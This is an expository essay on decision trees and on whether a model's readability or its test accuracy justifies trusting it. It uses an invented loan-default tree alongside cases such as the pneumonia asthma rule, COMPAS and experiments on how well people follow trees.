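# Interpretable models, estimated accuracy and whether users should trust them

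## What a decision tree is, and what it means to trust one

A decision tree is a predictive model made up of a sequence of questions about a case. Each answer leads either to another question or to a prediction. The end point that holds a prediction is called a leaf, and the series of answers leading to it is called a path. Morgan and Sonquist published the first algorithm for learning a tree from data in 1963. The most commonly used method today, CART (short for "classification and regression trees"), dates from 1984, according to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026).

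Part of the appeal of a decision tree is that a person can read it. Anyone can start at the top, answer the questions about a case and reach the same prediction as the computer. A model whose rules a person can inspect and follow like this is called interpretable, or readable. The opposite is a black box, a model whose workings are secret or too complex for a person to follow. Many writers think a readable model deserves more confidence than a black box. But people deciding whether to use a model usually also have a figure for how often its predictions have been right, and it is not obvious how much weight to give that figure and how much to give readability.

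An invented example will help to keep the two apart. A lender has records of 1,000 past loans and wants to predict which new borrowers will default. Its analysts run a tree-learning program on 800 of the loans and obtain this tree:

1. Did the borrower miss a payment in the last year? If not, the prediction is repayment. If so, go to question 2.
2. Does the borrower's debt exceed 40% of income? If so, the prediction is default. If not, go to question 3.
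3. Has the borrower been in the job for under a year? If so, the prediction is default. If not, it is repayment.

The tree has three questions and four leaves. The paths differ in length, so not every fact about a borrower affects every prediction. Somebody with a clean payment record and debts of 90% of income reaches the first leaf after one question, so the debt doesn't affect the prediction.

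### How a program learns a tree

Nobody at the lender wrote these questions, which was the method's original attraction. Builders of expert systems at the time got their rules by interviewing specialists. This typically produced a few rules per day, and a complex task could require hundreds or thousands. In *Induction of Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1986) wanted to avoid this bottleneck by using a program that worked from past cases instead of interviews.

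The program begins with all the training loans in one group and tries every question that the records allow, including every possible threshold for a numerical attribute such as debt. Each question divides the group in two, and the program keeps the question that leaves the two new groups least mixed. It then splits each of those groups in the same way, and so on down the tree. Computer scientists call this search greedy because each step takes the split that looks best at that moment and ignores how it will affect the splits below.

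To compare questions, the program needs a measure of how mixed a group is, or its impurity. The most popular measure, according to *CART-ELC* (2025), is the Gini impurity. If a share pₖ of the cases in a group has outcome k, then

H = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

With only two outcomes this comes to 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of defaults. The value is 0 when every loan in the group ended the same way and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half of them defaulted. The score of a split is the average impurity of the two groups that result, weighted by their sizes n₁ and n₂ out of n cases:

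G = (n₁/n)H₁ + (n₂/n)H₂

The program picks the question with the lowest G.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 160 of the lender's 800 training loans ended in default. The impurity before any split is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Suppose also that 200 of the borrowers had missed a payment, and that 104 of them defaulted, compared with 56 of the other 600. Splitting on missed payments gives two groups with impurities of 0.499 and 0.169, and the weighted average is 0.252. If 200 borrowers had a new job and 60 of them defaulted, compared with 100 of the other 600, splitting on the job question gives a weighted average of 0.313, only slightly below the 0.32 with no split. The question about missed payments therefore goes at the top of the tree.

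Quinlan's own program, ID3, chose questions in the same way but measured impurity by entropy, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, instead of the Gini impurity. Entropy is the average information, in bits, needed to state a case's outcome. Quinlan's example was a set of 14 Saturday mornings, nine suitable for an unspecified activity and five unsuitable, with an entropy of 0.940 bits. Asking about the outlook (sunny, overcast or rain) reduced this by 0.246 bits, humidity by 0.151, wind by 0.048 and temperature by 0.029, so ID3 put the outlook first.

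Greedy search is fast, but it does not guarantee the best tree. Finding an optimal tree is an NP-complete problem, according to *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the free Python library scikit-learn, which means that nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in every case. Quinlan acknowledged that ID3, though it generally found simple trees, could have overlooked better ones. The question at the top of the lender's tree scored best on its own, at the first step, on those 800 loans, but a different first question might have led to a better tree overall.

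### When to stop splitting

Without a limit, the splitting continues until every leaf is pure or the program runs out of questions. Quinlan noted that there is always a tree that classifies every training case correctly, unless two cases have identical attributes but different outcomes. Usually there are many such trees. For 800 loans, such a tree might have a hundred leaves or more, some with a single borrower, and much of it would reflect chance patterns in the sample. This is called overfitting, where the tree does well on the cases used to build it and worse on others.

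One remedy is to stop growing the tree early, by capping its depth or requiring a minimum number of cases in each leaf (scikit-learn's suggested starting values are a depth of three and a minimum of five cases). But a weak split sometimes makes a strong one possible beneath it, as the textbook chapter *Regression and Classification Trees* explains, and a program that stops at the weak split will miss the strong one.

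CART takes the other route. It grows a tree that is too large and then cuts branches off, which is pruning. The usual rule gives each possible pruned tree T a score,

Rα(T) = R(T) + αL

where R(T) is the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong, L is the number of leaves, and α is a penalty for each leaf. The program looks for the pruned tree with the lowest score. Suppose that the lender's third question, the one about the job, lowers the training error by one percentage point. It also turns one leaf into two. So it stays in the tree if α is below 0.01, and the program removes it if α is higher.

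To set α, CART chooses the tree size with the lowest error in cross-validation, as *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (2014) describes. Training error can't guide this choice, because adding leaves almost always lowers it. Cross-validation divides the data into parts (say, ten parts of 80 loans each), grows a tree on all but one part, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been left out once.

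Quinlan argued that when two trees both fit the training cases, it is sensible to prefer the simpler one, because it is more likely to capture real structure in the problem and so to classify new cases correctly. This argument is about accuracy and would hold even if nobody ever looked at the tree. Small trees are also easier to read, but that is a separate benefit.

### The lender's tree on 200 test loans

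Analysts grow the tree on training data and use validation data to choose between versions of it, such as one with the question about the job and one without. Cross-validation can do the same without a fixed validation set. Analysts keep a test set out of both training and model choice, and use it to estimate how well the finished tree will do on new cases. They need this third set because the version that does best on the validation data may have done so partly by luck.

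The lender kept 200 of its 1,000 loans for the test, and 40 of them ended in default. The invented results, leaf by leaf, are these:

| Path | Prediction | Test loans | Defaults | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | Repayment | 150 | 14 | 136 |
| Missed payment, high debt | Default | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Missed payment, low debt, new job | Default | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Missed payment, low debt, older job | Repayment | 20 | 4 | 16 |
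| All loans | | 200 | 40 | 174 |

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model predicts correctly, here 174 out of 200, or 87%. With only 200 loans, the true figure could easily be a few points higher or lower. Most borrowers repay, so predicting repayment for every loan would have been right 160 times out of 200. This 80% is the baseline, the accuracy of always predicting the most common outcome. The tree's three questions improve on it by seven percentage points, or 14 loans.

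The baseline, however, predicts none of the 40 defaults, whereas the tree predicts 22. The tree also predicts default for eight borrowers who repaid. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of error costs, which accuracy does not measure. Of the 18 defaults that the tree misses, 14 are in the first leaf, which holds borrowers with a clean record and asks nothing more about them. The question about the job adds little accuracy. Without it, the 30 borrowers with a missed payment and low debt, ten of whom defaulted, would share one leaf that predicts repayment. The tree would then classify 172 loans correctly, or 86%.

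The error rate also varies from leaf to leaf. About 9% of the predictions in the first leaf are wrong, compared with 40% in the third, though the third leaf has only ten loans, so its estimate is very uncertain. A loan officer who knew only the overall error rate would not know about this variation.

### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Suppose now that the lender gives the tree to its loan officers. To trust a model is to be willing to rely on its predictions when errors would cause harm. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) treats risk as a precondition of trust and uses credit scoring as an illustration. The officer risks a default, and the applicant risks being refused a loan he deserves or charged a higher interest rate on it.

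Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a much-cited review from 2004, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An older definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, makes it a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us* connects the two. It supposes that a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk, and that the willingness results from this. On either definition trust is a state of mind, so measuring it requires asking people about it.

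Reliance is behaviour, so an observer can count how often an officer follows the tree's prediction or overrules it. Trust makes reliance more likely, but either can occur without the other. An officer may trust the tree but have no time to consult it, or distrust it but follow it because her manager insists. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* ("XAI" stands for explainable artificial intelligence), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) show how easily research confuses the two. They compare two experiments that both set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan counted how often people followed a machine's judgement on whether a hotel review was genuine, and found that explanations increased "trust". Cheng and colleagues gave people a questionnaire about an algorithm for university admissions, and found that showing its inner workings improved their understanding but did not change their "trust". These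 results are compatible because the first experiment measured behaviour and the second measured attitude.

Neither trust nor reliance is good in itself. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty left a faulty automatic navigation system alone for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. They also mention paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define overreliance as following a wrong prediction and under-reliance as rejecting a correct one. They add that a person who accepts everything an accurate system recommends may do well but still not be relying on it appropriately, because she is exercising no judgement of her own. An officer who followed the lender's tree on all 200 test loans would have been right 87% of the time and would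 have overrelied on it in the other 26 cases.

Jacovi and Miller distinguish trust, which belongs to the person, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the model. A model is trustworthy if it can do what people trust it to do, and that task has to be specified. The lender's tree may be trustworthy for classifying more than four loans in five correctly, but it is plainly not trustworthy for catching nearly all defaults. Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it.

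Their test for this is to change the model and see whether the trust changes. Suppose an officer trusts the tree because it runs inside attractive software. If the analysts secretly replaced the tree with a much worse one, she would trust it just as much. Her trust is therefore unwarranted on this definition, even while the good tree is in place and nothing goes wrong. Likewise, if she trusts the tree only because it is short and clear, she would also trust an equally short and clear tree with its predictions reversed.

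Jacovi and Miller recognize two sources of warranted trust. One is the model's reasoning, when a person can follow it and finds that it agrees with what they already have grounds to believe about the problem. The other is the model's record, when the cases in the evaluation resemble future cases. The loan officer has access to both, since she can read the tree's four paths and look up its test result. If the tree predicts that a new applicant will repay, how much confidence in that prediction does her reading of the tree justify, and how much does the 87% test result justify?

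## Why being able to read a model might justify trusting it

A loan officer who reads the decision tree will probably feel more at ease with it. *Ethics of AI in Radiology*, a review of the ethical literature on medical imaging, holds that people trust what they can understand. But trust based only on a tree's clarity is unwarranted, and the international panel behind *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* agreed that only warranted trust should be encouraged. The loan officer's trust is warranted only if reading the tree helps her judge how well it will work.

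Writers who favour readable models suggest several benefits when a loan officer can read the decision tree she uses. She can compare its rules with what people already know about borrowers. She may notice faults in the data behind the rules, and she can see which facts about an applicant the tree ignores. She also reads the model itself rather than an approximation of it. An applicant who can see the rules can dispute a refusal. These claims need separate evidence, and the best-known case, from medicine, mainly concerns comparing a model's rules with existing knowledge.

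### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Outpatient care is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, also safer.

The researchers compared models by their AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On test results alone, a neural network was the obvious choice. It scored 0.86 on one dataset, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient, scored 0.77. On a second dataset the network led by about 0.02.

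The project was also trying out a program that learned rules. The rules were less accurate than the network, but people could read them. One was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, but Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the researchers asked doctors about the rule, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. These patients probably also paid more attention to their breathing and sought help sooner. The care was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

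The rule was dangerous for the hospitals' purpose, because a model that rated asthmatics as low-risk might lead doctors to send them home without the care that had made their risk low.

Test accuracy could not reveal this fault. The test patients came from the same records as the training patients, and the asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care. A model that predicted a low risk for them was therefore right, and correcting it would probably have lowered its score. The test measured how well a model predicted deaths under existing treatment, but the hospitals wanted to know who would die if sent home.

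The researchers knew several ways to correct the network's error about asthma, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients. They worried more about similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. So they rejected the network and used logistic regression instead. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the error was in a single negative weight, which they could set to zero or make positive.

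Nobody had actually seen the asthma rule in the network. The researchers inferred that the network must have learned it because the rule program had. This was a reasonable inference, but it only went so far, as became clear two decades later when Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died. This time they used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so that a doctor can look at the effect of age or temperature on a graph. They also used an extension called GA2M, which adds some effects of pairs of inputs. On 4,352 test patients, the models scored as follows:

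| Model | Can a person read it? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | No | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (also many trees combined) | No | 0.849 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.854 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.858 |

The curves showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. According to Caruana, the rule program of the 1990s had produced no rule about chest pain, but he believes the old network had learned that pattern too. If he is right, anyone who used the rules to repair the network would have fixed the asthma problem and missed the chest pain problem.

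Reading the curves did not settle which of the surprising patterns were faults. Caruana and colleagues suspected that the patterns for lung disease and chest pain had the same problem as the one for asthma, but wanted further investigation before removing them. The curve for age was harder to interpret, because risk jumped at 67 and again at 86. The researchers suggested that the first jump might reflect retirement, which can change people's activity and insurance, and that the second might reflect doctors treating the very old differently or might be an artefact of the model. Readers can think of an explanation for almost any curve, so the plausibility of a rule is weak evidence for it. Finding a rule that conflicts with what doctors know is more useful, because it gives them something definite to investigate.

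Caruana points out that an insurer who wants to forecast deaths under existing treatment should keep the asthma pattern, because it makes the forecasts more accurate. A reader therefore has to know what the model is for, as well as its rules, to judge whether a pattern is a fault.

The same thing could happen to the invented lender. Suppose its staff had called every borrower with high debt each month and kept most of them paying. High debt would then look safe in the records, and a tree trained on them might predict that these borrowers would repay. Its predictions would also match the results of the 200 test loans, since the staff had called those borrowers too. A loan officer who read the tree would probably object. If nobody read it, and the lender stopped the calls because the tree rated these borrowers as safe, many of them would default.

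### Faults in the data

The pneumonia model also had an odd curve for heart rate. It predicted high risk for very slow and very fast heart rates, but nearly the same risk for all rates from 40 to 120. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Apparently the people who compiled the records had treated all these rates as normal and entered them as zero, which was the value for 91% of patients. Testing would again have missed the problem, because the test records used the same coding. But a hospital that entered actual heart rates would have given the model values that were missing from its training data.

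Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had a similar experience with New York's electricity grid. From 2007 her team tried to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode, using trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground equipment going back to the 1880s. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) recalls that no complex method did better than logistic regression. The team could also discuss the logistic regression model with the power engineers, whose comments helped them find problems in the dataset and refine the question they were asking. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) had reported that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Correcting the data improved the predictions more than switching algorithms did.

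This is one team's account of one project, and other checks on the data might have caught some of the same errors. It also supports a more modest claim than the asthma case, where reading the model exposed something that no test on those records could have shown. Here, the engineers' reading improved the data, which made the model more accurate, and a test could measure the improvement. Even someone who cared only about accuracy would have had every reason to consult the engineers.

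People can also find faults of this kind in black boxes. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that was responding to the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of machine, not a disease. She argues that a readable model would have exposed this, but Zech and colleagues, who built the network, noticed it without one. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes how DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays and found that many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. With a black box, however, somebody has to suspect a problem and devise a way to look for it.

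### Facts that the model leaves out

American courts use a commercial system called COMPAS to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. According to Rudin, its predictions don't account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but she suspects many don't know they need to. If they could read the model, they would see that the seriousness of the crime was missing from it.

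The invented lender's tree has similar gaps. Suppose an applicant with a clean payment record mentions that her employer is closing next month. The tree predicts repayment after a single question. The officer can see that employment has no effect on this path and that nothing in the tree covers future job loss, so the officer has a good reason to depart from the prediction. With a black box, she wouldn't know whether the model had already allowed for the risk, and she might count it twice.

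A list of inputs would provide part of this benefit. The company that sells COMPAS could tell judges that the system does not use the seriousness of the crime, without revealing how it works. But a list would not show whether an input affected a particular prediction. Debt is an input to the lender's tree, for example, but it does not affect predictions for applicants with a clean record. Even someone who reads the whole tree and sees that it leaves out the closure of the employer has to guess how much the closure raises the risk of default.

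It is harder to tell when an applicant is unlike any borrower in the training data. The tree would classify somebody with debts of nine times her income without any warning, even if no past borrower had owed half as much. Plots can show this better. Caruana and colleagues drew error bars on their curves, and the bars were wide for patients over 90 because the data included few of them. They also recommended showing doctors how many patients each part of a curve was based on.

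### An explanation that is the model itself

Companies that sell black boxes often offer explanations with them. A common method is to train a simpler model to imitate the black box and show that model to users. This is a post-hoc explanation, which means that a separate method explains a prediction after the black box has made it. Rudin argues that nobody should rely on such explanations when the stakes are high. She reasons that if an explanation matched the black box in every case, people could use it instead of the black box, so any explanation worth having alongside the original must be wrong about it in some cases.

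An imitation can match the original model's predictions while using different information. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this conclusion didn't follow, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. The journalists' model could not show whether COMPAS uses race in some other way.

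Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a prediction. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a transverse flute. The two maps look almost the same. They show which parts of the photograph the network used, but not how it used them.

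She goes too far in arguing that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, people cannot trust the explanations, and so cannot trust the black box either. An inaccurate explanation is not evidence that the predictions are inaccurate, and the predictions' record might give people good grounds for trusting them. But a poor explanation does undermine the other benefits of reading a model. If doctors had checked an imitation of the pneumonia network and found nothing odd about asthma, the network itself could still have rated asthmatics as low-risk. With a readable model, doctors check the rule that makes the prediction. That rule may still be wrong about pneumonia, even though it describes the model exactly.

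Rudin proposes building a readable model from the start instead. To replace COMPAS, she offers a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, its rates of correct and incorrect predictions were similar to those of COMPAS. Her case is easiest to accept when the readable model is about as accurate as the black box, as here, but how often that happens is disputed. Rudin had not come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, although she allowed that one might exist.

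She also believes that the market favours black boxes for reasons unrelated to quality. A company can charge for a secret formula but can hardly sell three rules that fit on a card. It also doesn't suffer when a prisoner serves too long a sentence because of an error in his score. She therefore suggests that the law might ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models were on the same task, which would at least force companies to try them.

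*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a related argument, that even one wrong prediction may be too many when the stakes are high. Readable models make wrong predictions too, so this argument favours them only if a judge or doctor who reads the model can catch some of its errors before they do harm. Only experiments can show whether people manage to do this.

### Contesting a decision

People scored by a model can also help catch errors, and they have a stronger motive than the people who use it. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. (If the mistakes are independent, the share is 73%.) A defendant who cannot see how the score works cannot tell which mistakes matter. Part of the problem is the number of inputs. At the same error rate, only about 3% of applicants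 to the invented lender would have a mistake in any of the three facts that its tree uses.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, says that for people to contest decisions, an explanation must give clear reasons that could turn out to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are. The lender's tree meets the first requirement. Suppose it predicts default for an applicant because he missed a payment, has low debt and started his job within the last year. If he proves he has been in the job for three years, the officer can see at once that the prediction changes. He could also challenge the rule itself by pointing out that four of the ten test borrowers on that path repaid. But a readable tree doesn't create an appeals procedure, so whether anyone reconsiders his application is up to the lender.

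A lender using a black box can offer something similar by telling an applicant the smallest change that would have altered the result, such as having $1,000 less debt. This may be enough for someone who wants to know what to do next. Rudin objects that which change is smallest may differ from person to person, and that the explanation still can't account for facts outside the database. The applicant also can't question the rule, because he never sees it.

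A drawback of openness is that applicants who know the rules can try to manipulate their scores. Lipton describes how people improve their American credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. Their debt falls as a share of their limit, though they are no more able to repay it. FICO, the company behind the best-known score, chose logistic regression partly because it is interpretable, and publishes advice on raising one's score. Rudin replies that a system open to such tricks is badly designed, and that raising a credit score ought to require becoming a better borrower. That is a good aim, but a lender can use only the facts it has, and applicants can influence some of those without becoming more able to repay.

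Applicants benefit from being able to dispute a refusal, even if this hardly affects how often the tree is right. Unlike the other claims, this is a reason to think the lender's procedure is fairer, and only indirectly a reason to believe the next prediction.

### Judging a model by its results

Lipton asks what readability could add if the officer doesn't care about disputes and wants only correct predictions. He points out that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, sufficient accuracy already justifies it. If trust means feeling comfortable with a model, understanding the model may produce that feeling without serving any purpose.

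Lipton then suggests meanings of trust that a single accuracy figure doesn't cover. One concerns which cases a model gets wrong. People lose nothing by handing decisions to a model that makes mistakes only where they would too, but someone should supervise a model that fails on cases people find easy. The lender could check this without reading the tree, by comparing its errors with the loan officers' errors on the same loans. Lipton also considers tests that measure something other than what users care about. A model that forecasts crime rates to help police decide where to send officers may be accurate yet take no account of racial bias in its training data. He thinks this kind of mismatch is why people demand interpretable models at all. It follows that reading the model adds much less when the test measures what users care about, on cases like those the model will face.

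Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. He wants people to study how a model behaves instead of how it works. He says we already rely on other black boxes this way. Doctors use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, then gradually stop worrying as the device keeps working.

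These examples show that trust does not always require understanding. But the pacemaker patient is in an unusually good position, since he can check the device within a minute and as often as he likes. A lender, however, may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

A related argument is that medicine should judge models as it judges drugs, by tested reliability and benefit to patients. Grote calls this view reliabilism and attributes it to London (2019) and to Durán and Jongsma (2021). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood, but they accept both drugs because they work. Convincing explanations, meanwhile, have led to harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing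 more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong.

Grote replies that a model's performance does not carry over to new settings the way a drug's effect does. A model may fail when a hospital labels its data differently, uses other cameras or treats different patients. Neural networks are especially vulnerable because they use so many inputs and often exploit accidental features of the training data. This is a fair objection to relying on a single test, but it does not yet support readable models, which can also fail in new settings. Grote concedes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to generalise well, but he values it because it helps auditors find accidental features in the training data that the model exploits.

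The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because a drug trial measures what happens to patients when doctors give them the drug, while a test score measures only whether predictions match outcomes in old records. The equivalent of a drug trial would be to have some hospitals use the model to decide whom to admit. Such a trial might well have exposed the asthma fault, but only after patients with asthma had died at home. The pneumonia researchers had planned a clinical trial and thought the network too risky to include. They had needed only to read the rules and talk with the doctors to learn of the danger in advance. So even someone who regards a trial as the final proof has a reason to want a readable model before the trial begins.

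Reliabilists can answer that nobody needed to read the model to see the problem, because they could have asked how the hospitals had treated the patients in the records. Every patient's outcome, not just the asthmatics', reflected the care they had received, so the data could not show what would happen to patients sent home. On this view, changing the weight for asthma was a patch on a model that nobody should have used for admissions. This is a strong reply, and readable models do carry the danger that a reader will fix the one rule that looks wrong and believe she has fixed the model. But people often fail to ask the right question about their data until something prompts them, and as Caruana tells it, the researchers asked the doctors this one only after the strange rule had appeared.

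Grote groups Krishnan, who wrote *Against Interpretability*, with Lipton and others who think that opacity matters only when it gets in the way of some purpose. This seems the right approach, because it asks whether each use needs a readable model instead of demanding readability in general. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments on both sides, including the view that doctors who are satisfied that a technology is accurate and reliable don't need an explanation of every recommendation. That may be enough for a prediction that doctors can soon check, but whether it is enough for the decision to send a patient home depends on what the evidence of accuracy measured.

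Russell and Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, call a good test score necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model. The pneumonia network shows why it isn't sufficient. A good score is still necessary because sensible rules can predict badly. The invented lender could build a tree entirely from questions that any banker would approve of and find that it predicted no better than the 80% baseline.

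### Whether simple models generalise better

Quinlan's argument for small trees is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The argument does not depend on anyone reading the trees, and learning theory appears to support it.

Suppose that a program chooses from M models, all fixed before anyone looks at the data, using n training cases. Let R be the chosen model's share of errors on those cases, and E its share of errors on the whole population from which they came. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

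E ≤ R + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which the chance that any one model's training error understates its true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). With M models, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most M times that bound. Setting M·e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula. The fewer models the program chooses from, the less likely it is that one of them fits the training data by luck.

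Suppose the lender's records allow 50 yes-or-no questions, another invented number. A tree with three questions can have five shapes, with 50³ ways to fill in the questions and 2⁴ ways to assign predictions to the four leaves, so there are at most ten million such trees. With 800 training loans and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.109. The lender can therefore be 95% confident that its chosen tree's true error is no more than 11 percentage points above the training error, provided it decided in advance to use three questions. For trees with a hundred leaves, the margin is 61 points, which makes the guarantee useless.

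The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected that this result depends on the number of candidates, not their simplicity. The formula doesn't include the length of a tree or whether anyone can read it. Suppose the analysts had written down ten trees before seeing the data, each with a hundred leaves. M would be 10 and the margin under six points, about half of what it was for the three-question trees. Restricting a program to short trees is one way to reduce the number of candidates, but any other restriction made in advance works equally well. A tree with three questions would also count as small even if no loan officer could interpret the quantities in those questions.

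The lender has little need of this argument. The bound limits how far the training error can understate the error on new loans, whereas the 200 test loans give a direct estimate of that error for a tree of any length.

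## How much a person can learn from reading a decision tree

Reading a tree helps a loan officer only if she reads it correctly. She has to follow the questions to the right leaf, which is easy with the lender's three questions but harder with thirty. Even if she reaches the right leaf, she may be wrong about which facts decided the prediction or why those facts are associated with default.

### Following the questions

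Researchers call a model simulatable if a person can work out its prediction from the input and the model. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019) tested whether 1,000 people recruited online could do this. Each participant saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and tried to work out what each one predicted for a given set of numbers. The researchers then changed one of the numbers slightly and asked for the new prediction. Participants followed the tree on a diagram and calculated the other two models' predictions on worksheets of multiplications and additions. The data were artificial, so nobody could guess the answers from general knowledge. Every model was at least 99% accurate on its test data.

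The researchers analysed the answers of the 930 people who got a simple sum right and said they had done their best. These are the shares who answered correctly:

| Model | Original numbers | Changed numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Someone guessing would be right half the time on each question and a quarter of the time on both. People clearly did best with the trees, though part of the gap may come from the worksheets. The researchers acknowledge that they tested each model with only one way of presenting it.

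The failures with the trees are more surprising, because participants only had to compare numbers and follow lines on a diagram. Almost a quarter of them gave the wrong prediction. Someone who reaches the wrong leaf has a roughly even chance of finding the right prediction there, so the share who reached the wrong leaf may have been closer to half.

Friedler and colleagues studied the effect of size by counting the basic operations a computer performs to reach a prediction. Each question in a tree takes three operations: fetching a value, comparing it with the threshold and checking whether the path has ended. Reaching a leaf five questions down takes 17 operations, and reaching one ten questions down takes 32. By the same count, the longest paths in the lender's tree take 11. People took longer with all three kinds of model as the number of operations rose, and they also made more mistakes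 with trees. The other two models showed no clear trend in accuracy, perhaps because they varied less in size.

This count covers the path for a single case. To check the whole tree for a rule like the one about asthma, an officer has to read every path. A tree can have a hundred paths even if none is longer than seven questions. The experiment did not test how well people read a whole tree this way.

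Trees also seem easier to follow than some other readable models. *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, an undated working paper by Bastani, Bastani and Kim, compared a tree with a rule list, a series of rules in which the first one that applies gives the prediction. Both models predicted diabetes, and 46 graduate students answered five similar questions about each. The students did better with the tree, although it was larger. On one question, 91% were right with the tree and 65% with the rule list. Many students found the rule that applied to a patient but then also applied later rules. A tree makes this mistake less likely because a path stops at its leaf.

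A more recent experiment adds little to these results. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) asked 50 people to work out the next move of a tree that imitates a program trained to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, in four situations. The paper gives the results only as charts. It is also unclear whether participants used the published tree, because the inputs in the questions run into the thousands, while those in the paper's worked example for that tree are all below 12.

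The inputs to the tree in the worked example are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. Qian and colleagues admit that nobody knows what these numbers stand for. A reader can check that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and correctly conclude that the program will make move 7. She has then simulated the tree perfectly, but she still doesn't know whether Ms. Pac-Man is chasing fruit or running from a ghost.

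A tree's questions may mean little to a reader who doesn't know the subject, even if they are in plain language. Bastani and colleagues interviewed 17 professionals who used predictive models or planned to. Some worked for charities that wanted to predict, for example, which regions had many girls out of school. They had little experience of choosing such regions themselves and didn't feel able to spot a model's errors from its rules. The pneumonia researchers, by contrast, could ask doctors who already knew that asthma is dangerous.

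### Conditions that make no difference

A path can include facts that make no difference to the prediction, even though it looks like a list of reasons. Suppose a lender's tree predicts default for an applicant who missed a payment, has low debt and started his job within the last year. An officer might give him all three facts as the reasons, but the missed payment and the new job are enough. If his debt were high, the tree would already have predicted default at the second question.

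In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) call a path redundant if some of its conditions guarantee the prediction whatever the other facts are. To find the conditions that matter, they take every leaf with a different prediction and list the conditions on the path that rule it out. An explanation has to keep at least one condition from each list. In the applicant's case, two leaves predict repayment. Only the missed payment rules out the leaf for clean records, and only the new job rules out the leaf for older jobs, so the explanation needs both but can leave out the low debt.

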